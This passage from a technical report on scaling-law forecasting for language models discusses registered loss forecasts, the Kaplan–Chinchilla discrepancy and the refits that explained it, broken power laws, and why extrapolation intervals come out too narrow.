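| Snowball, 67 billion, 2 billion active | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Loss target | Within 1% |
| 535 billion, 23 billion active | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Minimum performance on Paloma | On course in early September; finished on 5 November |

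Scaling-law forecasts like these assume that the large run will train stably. Dial, who led the design of the 535-billion-parameter model, spent much of the preceding month looking for problems that might make training fail. On GPUs, a numerical error made the output layer's weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. Another fault involved the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In a small test model, the largest spike in its gradient was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. Raising the embedding's learning rate by 20 percent increased the largest spike to 60 times the median, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to 700 times. The small runs' loss curves would have been perfectly smooth despite this fault, so the team changed how it trained the embedding.

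This model's tuning rule is also more explicit than Delphi's. The learning rate is proportional to the square root of the batch size and inversely proportional to the number of training tokens and the network's width, each raised to a power of about 0.35. For example, doubling the number of training tokens lowers the learning rate by about a fifth.

### When a run beats its forecast

A forecast is just as wrong when a model's loss comes in 1 percent below it as when it comes in 1 percent above, even though a lower loss means a better model. When the loss is lower than predicted, the scaling law may have overestimated the irreducible loss, or the large run may have been better tuned than the small ones. A single result isn't enough to tell which.

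Developers also have an incentive to forecast cautiously. Either of the two curves in the invented case would be a defensible choice, and a developer who registers 2.72 instead of 2.68 has a good chance of beating the forecast. Registration doesn't prevent this, but a series of forecasts would reveal it, because nearly all the misses would fall on the same side. Marin has published too few forecasts for that check.

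Open Athena called its forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run "a lower bound on performance", because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Only a result worse than the bound would contradict the forecast. If the model does much better, the scaling law may have been too pessimistic, or the improvements may have worked.

During the run, the team altered the data mixture twice, changed how it distributed the experts among the chips, and lengthened the passages the model reads from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. A clean test of the effect of these changes would require a second run of the same size without them, which nobody will pay for. A cheaper approach is to make the same changes to the small runs, refit the law and publish a dated revision of the forecast. The team could also extrapolate the large run's own loss curve just before each change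 and compare the extrapolation with the actual loss. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tests this kind of extrapolation on completed runs that gave Delphi models further training. It fits a curve to the first part of each run and scores its prediction of the final loss on mathematical text. These are hindcasts, but the method would work on a live run.

In the opposite, more worrying case, a developer who sees the loss drifting above the forecast could change the data or the learning rate until the loss matches it, and then report that the forecast was accurate. Marin streams its training logs publicly, so outsiders could at least see that something had changed.

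An accurate loss forecast does not show that the model is good. Snowball's loss came within 1 percent of its target, but *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) places the finished model nine to fifteen months behind the best openly available models of similar size.

### A short record from one team

Marin's three completed forecasts all came within 1 percent of the actual results. If each forecast had only a 37 percent chance of coming that close, all three would still do so about one time in twenty. Even that calculation assumes the runs were independent, but the same team did all three within a few months, using related recipes.

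The team also chooses designs partly for their predictability. Dial writes that registering a forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably, and a design that departed far from the earlier runs had to offer a larger advantage to justify the risk. The record therefore shows that developers can make their runs predictable when they try to, but it is much weaker evidence about the predictability of runs at a company that changes its architecture and data with every model.

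AI companies have a reason not to register forecasts, since a forecast that others can check reveals a good deal about the planned run. A company could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code that fixes the text without revealing it, and releasing the text once training ends. Outsiders would then know that the forecast was made before the run. They would also need to know how many hashes the company had published, because it could register ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

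## Kaplan, Chinchilla and the errors found by refitting

Developers also use scaling laws to design training runs, especially to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In the field's best-documented failed extrapolation, developers relied for about two years on a law that led them to make their largest models several times too big for their compute budgets.

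### Two laws and one budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the training data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They saw no deviation from their power laws at the largest scales they tried, although they knew that the trends had to level off eventually.

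The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By early 2022 the largest models differed greatly in size, but each had trained on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

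1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses at one budget form a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size.
3. They fitted the five constants of the standard formula to all the final losses and calculated the best split from them. Under that formula, the best size grows as C^a with a = β/(α + β).

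The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so all three imply that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP shows how much the difference matters. The OpenAI law measures compute in petaflop-days, each 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and refers to the compute a run would need if it used very small batches. At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommend, a run needs twice as much, so Gopher's 6,667 petaflop-days count as 3,333:

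N = 1.3 billion × 3,333^0.73 ≈ 485 billion parameters

The number of tokens follows from C = 6ND.

| Law | Exponent for model size | Best size at Gopher's budget | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 485 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, method 1 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Method 2 | 0.49 | 61 billion | 1.6 trillion | 25 |
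| Method 3 | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |

At 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the OpenAI law and DeepMind's first method both give an optimal model size of 1 billion parameters, which is near the top of the range of sizes the OpenAI team had trained. The two laws diverge at larger compute budgets, and at Gopher's budget their optimal sizes differ sevenfold.

DeepMind tested the two laws against each other at two scales. At 10²¹ FLOP, it trained two models close to the sizes the laws give, 4.74 billion parameters for OpenAI's law and 2.80 billion for its own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard text collection called the Pile, and scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60.0.

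The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its weights. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, which is enough to establish that Gopher was too big but not to distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from one of 0.46.

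### What went wrong in the small models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the learning-rate schedule, a reasonable hypothesis, but two papers from 2024 found that the schedule was a minor cause. The learning rate normally rises over a short warmup and then decays. The OpenAI team had used a single schedule, designed for runs of about 131 billion tokens, and read off losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look less effective than they were.

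Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. The team had left out the embedding tables because the trends looked cleaner without them. This hardly matters in a large model, but in a small one the embeddings can outweigh everything else. From the sizes of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated

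N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. They make up about 5 percent of the total when N is 1 billion, half when N is 10 million, and more than four fifths when N is 1 million.

If the best amount of data is proportional to total parameters, the true exponent is 0.5. In very small models, total parameters grow only as N^(1/3), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters, so the best amount of data D does too. Compute without embeddings, C = 6ND, then grows as N^(4/3), which means N grows as C^(3/4). Excluding embeddings therefore gives an exponent of 0.75, very close to OpenAI's 0.73, without any fault in the training.

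Pearce and Song confirmed this by simulation. They generated losses from DeepMind's formula for 20 model sizes across OpenAI's range, left out the embeddings, and obtained exponents of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

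In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected its faults step by step, over more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from an exponent of 0.88, which the OpenAI team had measured at a fixed batch size before adjusting it to 0.73.

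| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer turns the network's final state into probabilities for the next token. Ignoring it understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest.

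The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters should finish its entire training in fewer tokens than that. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was efficient just to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of data look high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it has parameters.

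The last error was poor tuning of the batch size and learning rate. With batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Using smaller batches and a separate learning rate for each model size lowered the small models' loss considerably and hardly changed the larger models' loss.

On RefinedWeb, correcting the count accounts for 38 percent of the total fall in the exponent, and correcting warmup and tuning for 31 percent each. On OpenWebText2, correcting the count accounts for almost half. These shares would probably change if the corrections were applied in a different order. Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had proposed as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up gave an exponent of 0.50 without it.

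Pearce and Song thus attribute nearly the whole gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it to counting. They disagree partly because they are explaining different gaps. Pearce and Song start from the adjusted figure of 0.73, which already contains a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but brought back the old count and the old warmup, they got 0.717, so those two faults together are enough to explain the published figure. Pearce and Song's simulation also includes models with fewer than a thousand parameters, where embeddings dominate, so it gives the count more influence than it had in the experiments.

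Researchers would not have noticed the faulty set-up from the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the power law for the best model size explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the faulty set-up and 99.7 percent in the corrected one.

### Errors in the correction

DeepMind's third method gave a noticeably smaller model than the other two because of an error in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to a slight curvature in the data, combined with a fitting procedure that gave low-compute runs less weight.

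Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and refitted the formula:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

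Refitting raises the exponent for model size from about 0.46 to 0.51. At Gopher's budget, the refitted formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which nearly matches the Chinchilla model DeepMind built. The third method's original constants had given an allocation that conflicted with that design.

DeepMind's confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it suggested an error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the program stopped before reaching the minimum. DeepMind had estimated the uncertainty by refitting random subsets of the runs, and those fits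 stopped early too. They barely moved from their starting values, so their results were nearly identical and the interval came out too narrow.

Rounding introduced another error. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who calculated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget from the printed constants would have got 32 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

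The refit, which uses largely the same runs as the original fit, also changes the irreducible loss. For the Chinchilla model, the reducible loss is 0.23 with the original constants and 0.16 with the refitted ones.

By the refitted constants, a model that followed the OpenAI law, with 485 billion parameters and 198 billion training tokens, would end with a loss only about 2 percent above the best possible for its compute budget. But a run with a better split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with 30 percent of the compute. A better split could also have matched Gopher's loss with about half of its compute.

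The second method, which fits parabolas, has become the most popular of the three. Meta used it for Llama 3, and DeepSeek and Microsoft have used it too. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) from Open Athena and the University of Michigan found that it gives wrong answers even on noise-free data. They generated losses from DeepMind's formula, applied the method, and did not recover the original law.

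The error arises because the valley is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal, while a parabola is symmetrical. The parabola's lowest point therefore lies slightly to one side of the true one. This shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is right but every recommended size is wrong by a constant factor. For the Chinchilla constants, the error is 0.3 percent if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4 to 5 percent if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times that size. The error also grows with the gap between α and β, which is more often large in models that handle images or sound as well as text.

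The error can be much larger with real data. Czech and colleagues applied the second and third methods to Meta's published Llama 3 runs and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. The second method called for about 60 percent more tokens than the third. They estimate that this would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small relative to the error in tokens because loss changes little near the optimum.

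For Llama 3, most of the disagreement came from budgets at which Meta's models were not centred on the best size, or at which the valley was too flat to locate its lowest point. Once Czech and colleagues removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed. The valley's lopsidedness is not the main cause, since α and β are almost equal. These estimates of waste are differences between two fits, however, and nobody has trained the alternative model. On the Chinchilla data, the same comparison gives a waste of 37.9 percent before filtering and 12.5 percent after. Those figures are hard to reconcile with DeepMind's own result from the second method, whose 61 billion parameters are close enough to the refit's 72 billion that the waste would be about 1 percent.

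Czech and colleagues recommend the third method with a better fitting procedure. If α and β are fixed, the formula becomes linear in E, A and B, and a computer can solve for those three exactly. That leaves only α and β to search for, so it is feasible to try every combination on a fine grid. DeepMind had searched for all five constants at once from 4,500 starting points, but its program still stopped too soon.

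### What papers leave out

The refits were possible because DeepMind had published a detailed graph and left more precise constants in the source file of its paper. Many papers provide less. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fit a quantitative law, but only 28 describe how they fitted it. Nineteen provide code for the analysis, and 17 provide the measured scores or the models' checkpoints. Fifteen don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, which is the detail that accounts for the largest share of the Kaplan error.

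The survey proposes a checklist in four parts:

- the formula, including what each variable stands for and why the researchers chose it
- the training, including the number and range of models, the data, and how the settings change with size
- the data taken from the runs, including which checkpoints the analysis uses and any smoothing or interpolation
- the fit, including the measure of error, the algorithm and its starting values

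The errors in OpenAI's Kaplan law came from the definition of a variable and from training settings, those in DeepMind's third Chinchilla method from the fitting program, and those in the Llama 3 extrapolation from the choice of runs. The measure of error matters too. DeepMind used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs don't dominate the fit. The researcher chooses the threshold between small and large errors. When Hoffmann and colleagues raised it, the law fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

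Li and colleagues also have reservations about the work that settled the dispute. They note that Porian and colleagues based each of their laws on only 16 training runs and interpolated between checkpoints instead of using the raw losses. Porian and colleagues' largest models were also much smaller than DeepMind's. As a check, they trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute in their fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend. Their final law also gives a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's at the same compute budget, which is reassuring, although they knew that target in advance.

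### When the large run has the wrong settings

OpenAI's settings did less harm as models grew, but poorly chosen settings can also do more harm at larger sizes. Luke Metz's blog post *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling* describes an experiment at Google with simple image-recognition networks. Metz chose a learning rate that worked well for three narrow networks and kept it for all the others. Across eight networks, whose widths spanned more than two orders of magnitude, the loss fell along a neat straight line against the logarithm of width. He then trained a network a little over ten times wider than the widest of these, and it did far worse than the line predicted.

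To find out why, Metz trained networks of 12 widths at 12 learning rates, three times each, for a total of 432 runs. The best learning rate shrinks as the network gets wider. The original learning rate was good enough across the widths used for the fit but too high for wider networks. With a lower learning rate, the wide network came close to the original prediction. The best learning rate followed a power law in width, so a forecaster could extrapolate it too, but some other setting might then fail at the next order of magnitude.

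No developer can afford 432 runs at the size of a leading language model. Metz suggests treating a scaling law as a forecast of the best achievable loss, so that a higher loss is a sign of bad settings. This is useful for finding faults but risky as a test of the law, because a team that blames every miss on tuning will never find that the law is wrong. Blaming tuning is legitimate only if the team corrects the setting, repeats the run and gets the predicted loss, as Metz did.

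### How a held-out run can confirm the wrong law

In the experiment with wide networks, the larger run revealed the problem, but the OpenAI law could have passed the same kind of test. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla formula is exactly true, but a developer doesn't know it and trains three models with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, each at the size the OpenAI law gives. A power law plus a constant fits the three losses perfectly, and the developer extends it a hundredfold, to 10²³ FLOP, to forecast a loss of 2.077.

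The developer then trains the large model, again at the size the OpenAI law gives, 135 billion parameters. Its loss is 2.065, which is 0.6 percent below the forecast. That error is slightly smaller than the 0.7 percent that Gadre and colleagues achieved when extrapolating a similar distance. The forecast succeeds as a held-out test, even though a model with 29 billion parameters and more data would have reached 2.032 with the same compute. A run that divided its compute well between parameters and data could have reached 2.065 with 45 percent of the compute.

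The test doesn't reveal the problem because all four runs allocate their compute using the same bad rule. The forecast was accurate for that rule but gave no information about others.

Something similar happened in the real experiments. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget and found that the curve from OpenAI's set-up nearly coincided with the one from their fully corrected set-up, even though the exponents for model size were 0.84 and 0.50. Poor training had raised the small models' losses, while leaving out the output layer had understated their compute, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

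They did find that a power law with a floor extrapolated well to higher compute only in the fully tuned set-up, which suggests that poor extrapolation of the loss is a symptom of poor tuning. An inaccurate extrapolation is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in the small runs, but an accurate one is much weaker evidence that there is no fault.

To test a rule for dividing compute, a developer has to train at least one model that breaks it. DeepMind did this with a pair of models at 10²¹ FLOP, which together used about a third of one percent of Gopher's compute.

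## Power laws that bend, and error bars beyond the data

The researchers who refitted the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed about constants and training settings, but they all assumed that loss follows a power law. If the real curve bends somewhere beyond the largest run in the fit, better constants won't fix the extrapolation. Researchers have tried using more flexible functional forms, or prediction intervals wide enough to cover the resulting error.

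### Contests between functional forms

Analysts compare functional forms by repeating the held-out test on many finished scaling curves. They cut each curve at some point, fit every form to the part before the cut, and see which one best predicts the rest.

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued for judging scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, at a time when most papers reported only the best-fitting constants. For one image-recognition model, they fitted power laws with a floor to error rates after up to 500 million training images. Over that range, curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 lay almost on top of one another. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions between 1 and 2 billion images. Ten times the data removes 42 percent of the reducible error with an exponent of 0.24 and 60 percent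 with 0.40. A forecaster could not have picked 0.40 this way in advance, because the choice depends on results from the larger amounts of data. Extrapolation tests can only show which method of choosing a curve has worked on other data.

They compared four functional forms on about 90 curves, 72 of them from image classification and the rest from translation, language modelling and other language tasks. In each curve, x is the amount of training data and y is the error or loss. They fitted each form to the lower half of the range of x and scored it on the upper half.

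| Form | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = bx^−c | Falls forever, as a straight line on logarithmic axes |
| M2 | y = a + bx^−c | Levels off at a floor, a |
| M3 | y = b(1/x + g)^c | Also levels off, at bg^c |
| M4 | (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^h = bx^−c | Starts near the level of blind guessing, y₀, then falls and levels off at a |

M2 is the form behind most of the laws discussed so far, and M4 reduces to it when h is zero. The researchers added M4 because models trained on little data often do no better than guessing, and a power law does not describe that flat part of the curve. They tested both forms on an artificial problem, sorting points on a sphere into two classes after a fifth of the labels had been flipped at random, so no classifier could get its error below 20 percent. M4 was accurate with or without the results from small training sets, while M2 was accurate only when those results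 were excluded.

M4 extrapolated best on more than 70 percent of the image tasks. The translation test was to predict the loss at 512 million sentence pairs from results at up to 256 million. M1's error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.17 to 0.26, and M4's was 0.01 to 0.03. On language modelling, M2 did about as well as M4, presumably because those curves already followed a power law.

Because the data was cut at half, these extrapolations reached at most twice the largest amount in the fit, whereas developers want to predict runs hundreds of times larger.

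### A power law with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, entered a fifth form in the same contest. They borrowed it from astrophysics, where researchers use it for quantities that follow one power law over part of their range and another elsewhere:

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all the breaks, numbered i = 1 to n, are multiplied together. With no breaks, the formula is M2. The constants do the following:

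- a is the limit that y approaches with unlimited scale.
- b sets the overall height of the curve.
- c₀ is the exponent of the first segment. It is zero if the curve begins with a flat stretch of guessing.
- dᵢ is the scale at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in the exponent at that break, so the exponent after the first break is c₀ + c₁.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is. A small value gives a sharp corner and a large one a slow bend.

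A curve with one break has six constants to estimate, and each further break adds three. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it by extrapolation. The broken form gave the best predictions on 69 percent of the 72 image tasks, and the runner-up, M4, on 14 percent. On the 20 language tasks, the broken form was best on 75 percent, and no other form was best on more than 10 percent.

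The broken form can also describe curves that change direction. In double descent, the error falls as a model or its training set grows, then rises, and then falls again. M1, M2 and M3 can't follow such a curve because their slopes never change sign. M4 can't either, because it allows only one value of x for each value of y, and a curve that turns back passes through the same error more than once. The broken form can follow the curve because its exponent can change sign. If c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = −0.15 and c₂ = 0.15, the error falls, rises after the first break and falls again after the second. Caballero and colleagues fitted the form to published double-descent curves for translation models, and it predicted the held-out points well.

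Some of their other successes are less informative. They predicted GPT-3's benchmark scores at its largest size by fitting its scores at seven smaller sizes. They showed tasks on which seven points were enough and explained that the scores on many others were too noisy for this.

Counting wins also leaves out the size of the losses. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) independently repeated the comparison and added more curves, including 192 from Choshen and colleagues' collection. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of y, multiplied by 100, which is close to the percentage error in y when errors are small.

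| Curves | M2 | M4 | Broken form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 8.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Language (44) | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Choshen collection (192) | 5.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 |
| Double descent (16) | 11.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

On average, the broken form barely beat M4 on the image tasks, although it won far more of them. The original results suggest that large errors on some tasks raised its average. On one ImageNet task, its error was 0.7 percent, compared with 3.1 for M4 and 12.7 for M2, but on Caltech101 it missed by 15 to 21 percent in several cases where even M1 did better. On the Choshen collection, it had the largest error of all five forms. It had a clear advantage on the double-descent curves, which the other forms cannot describe.

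### Breaks that the data cannot show

However flexible a form is, an analyst can fit a break only if the data contain some trace of it. Consider an invented curve with a = 0, c₀ = 0.1 and a single break at scale d, where c₁ = −0.05 and f = 0.5. Past the break the exponent is only 0.05, so progress slows. Dividing this curve by the plain power law with the same b and c₀ leaves

(1 + (x/d)²)^0.025

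which is the factor by which the broken curve lies above the plain one.

| Scale | Gap between the curves |
|---|---|
| d/300 | 0.00003% |
| d/10 | 0.02% |
| d | 1.7% |
| 10d | 12% |
| 100d | 26% |

At 1/300 of the scale of the break, the two curves differ by less than one part in a million. Suppose that changing the random seed typically moves the loss by 0.5 percent. Even a forecaster who knew the plain curve exactly would need about 300 million training runs at that scale to average out enough noise to detect the difference. At a tenth of the break, the forecaster would need about 400 runs, and at the break itself, one or two would be enough to suspect a difference.

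A developer who missed the break and planned for the loss that the plain curve predicts at 10d would need about ten times the planned compute, because the broken curve doesn't reach that loss until about 100d.

A gradual break is easier to detect. With f = 2 instead of 0.5, the gap grows about tenfold between d/30,000 and d/300, where it reaches 0.56 percent. A careful series of runs might show it, but the forecaster could easily misread it, because a curve that slowly flattens towards a smaller exponent looks much like one approaching a floor.

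Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. They varied the size of the training set and averaged over more than a thousand random seeds at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. They then fitted a noiseless simulation of the same curve, to imitate having unlimited seeds. The fit still needed data up to about 415 examples, which is practically where the break occurs. They concluded that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the data, no existing method can extrapolate past it.

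More runs of the same kind therefore can't rule out a sharp break further on, but three other kinds of evidence may help. The first is theory. For example, Pearce and Song's formula for embeddings implies that the best model size grows with a different exponent for very small models than for large ones, and anyone could have used the architecture alone to calculate where the exponent changes. Developers also know roughly when they will run out of fresh text.

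A smoother measure of the same ability can also help, like those Marin extrapolated while its small models were still near chance on exams. The forecaster has to check that this measure starts to change earlier than the score, because otherwise it doesn't help.

The most dependable evidence is a run closer to the suspected break. Such a run may be worth more than dozens of cheap ones, because it tests the stretch of curve on which the forecast depends. (Trends over calendar time can break as well, and there nobody can buy an earlier look.)

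### Flexibility against stability

If a power law may break beyond the data, it seems prudent to fit a form that allows a break. But noise in the last few runs can look like the start of a bend, and a flexible curve will fit that noise.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared the two approaches on benchmark scores in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a two-constant power law for the logarithm of accuracy, and a broken power law with one break, to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then used each to predict runs with up to 6.7 times that compute.

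The power law had an average error of 2.0 percentage points and the broken form 2.5, although the broken form had fitted the smaller runs more closely. By count of benchmarks, they tied at six each:

| Benchmark | Power law | Broken form |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
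| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5, slightly lower |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

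The broken form cut the error to about a fifth on LAMBADA and WebQS. When it lost, though, it tended to lose by more points, which raised its average error.

Krajewski and colleagues also varied the cutoff between fitted and held-out runs. On most benchmarks, the power law's error stayed low at every cutoff, while the broken form's error varied more. On some benchmarks, though, the broken form extrapolated better. Consistency across cutoffs matters to a developer, who has only one set of small runs and can't know whether its cutoff happens to give an accurate forecast.

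The comparison tests more than the effect of breaks. Taking the logarithm of accuracy already gives the plain law an S-shape, so it can fit a score that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again without a break. The researchers also dropped runs within 5 points of chance when they fitted it. The result supports a simple form applied to a well-chosen quantity, but is weaker evidence about a straight power law on raw scores.

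To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few runs, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-out runs. They suggest using the same test to decide how many of the smallest runs to discard. This is a sensible precaution against fitting noise, but it can find only breaks within the data. A forecaster can add a cruder check by extrapolating with both forms. The choice of form hardly matters if the two forecasts agree at the planned scale, and any gap between them is a minimum estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

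### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute can get a prediction interval from any statistics program:

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted value, s is the typical scatter of the n runs around the line, x̄ is their average log compute, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and the chosen probability. The last term widens the interval as the prediction moves away from the data, but it covers only the uncertainty about which straight line is correct. The formula therefore accounts for extrapolation only if the true relationship is a straight line.

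Suppose a developer fits a line to 11 runs from the invented curve, spaced evenly between d/30,000 and d/300, with noise of 0.5 percent. The 95 percent interval at 10d is about ±2.7 percent, but the true loss there is 12 percent above the line. With a hundred times as many runs, the interval would shrink to about ±1 percent, but the true loss would still be 12 percent above the line.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured the problem on simulated data resembling losses from Pythia, a public family of language models. Beyond the range of the data, ordinary 95 percent intervals had joint coverage of only 61 percent. Part of this shortfall is expected if joint coverage means containing every held-out result at once. Intervals that are each right 95 percent of the time would contain all of ten independent results only about 60 percent of the time.

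The two researchers also prove that these intervals contain the true value too rarely whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scatter of the runs around the fit. When both are measured in logarithms, almost every forecast meets that condition, because the scatter in a good fit is around 0.01 and doubling the compute is a distance of 0.69.

### A Bayesian method

A Bayesian forecaster starts from a range of curves considered plausible in advance, called the prior, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The spread of the weighted curves gives the forecast interval. For scaling laws, the hard part is writing a prior that includes flat starts, breaks and double descent.

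Lee and colleagues defined their prior with a program that generates random scaling curves, rather than with a formula. They used it to make 1.6 million synthetic examples. Some of the curves simply fall, some fall in two to four segments, and some fall, rise and fall again. They cut each curve at some point and trained a transformer to predict the rest from the beginning, as a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. Given a new curve, the trained network produces a forecast with an interval in a single step.

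The network's typical errors were 2.8 percent on the image curves, 1.9 on language, 2.7 on the Choshen collection and 3.4 on double descent, all lower than those of the fixed formulas. It also avoids a weakness of the broken form, which predicts that the error will rise forever if the data end while it is rising. The network was trained only on synthetic curves that eventually come down again, so it predicts a fall at some uncertain point.

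However, the prior almost always excludes a further break when a synthetic curve is cut on a falling stretch. Lee and colleagues reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, and that training the network to expect one would make its intervals too wide and its predictions poor. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict typical curves well. But the resulting interval assumes that the current trend continues, and a developer planning a much larger run wants to know whether it will. In one of their double-descent examples, the data stopped during the first fall, and the network missed the rise that followed.

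The method was better calibrated than the rival Bayesian methods on three of the four groups of curves, but its calibration was still poor. The mean squared calibration errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, meaning that the stated probabilities typically differed by 23 to 34 percentage points from how often outcomes fell within the predicted ranges.

### Conformal intervals

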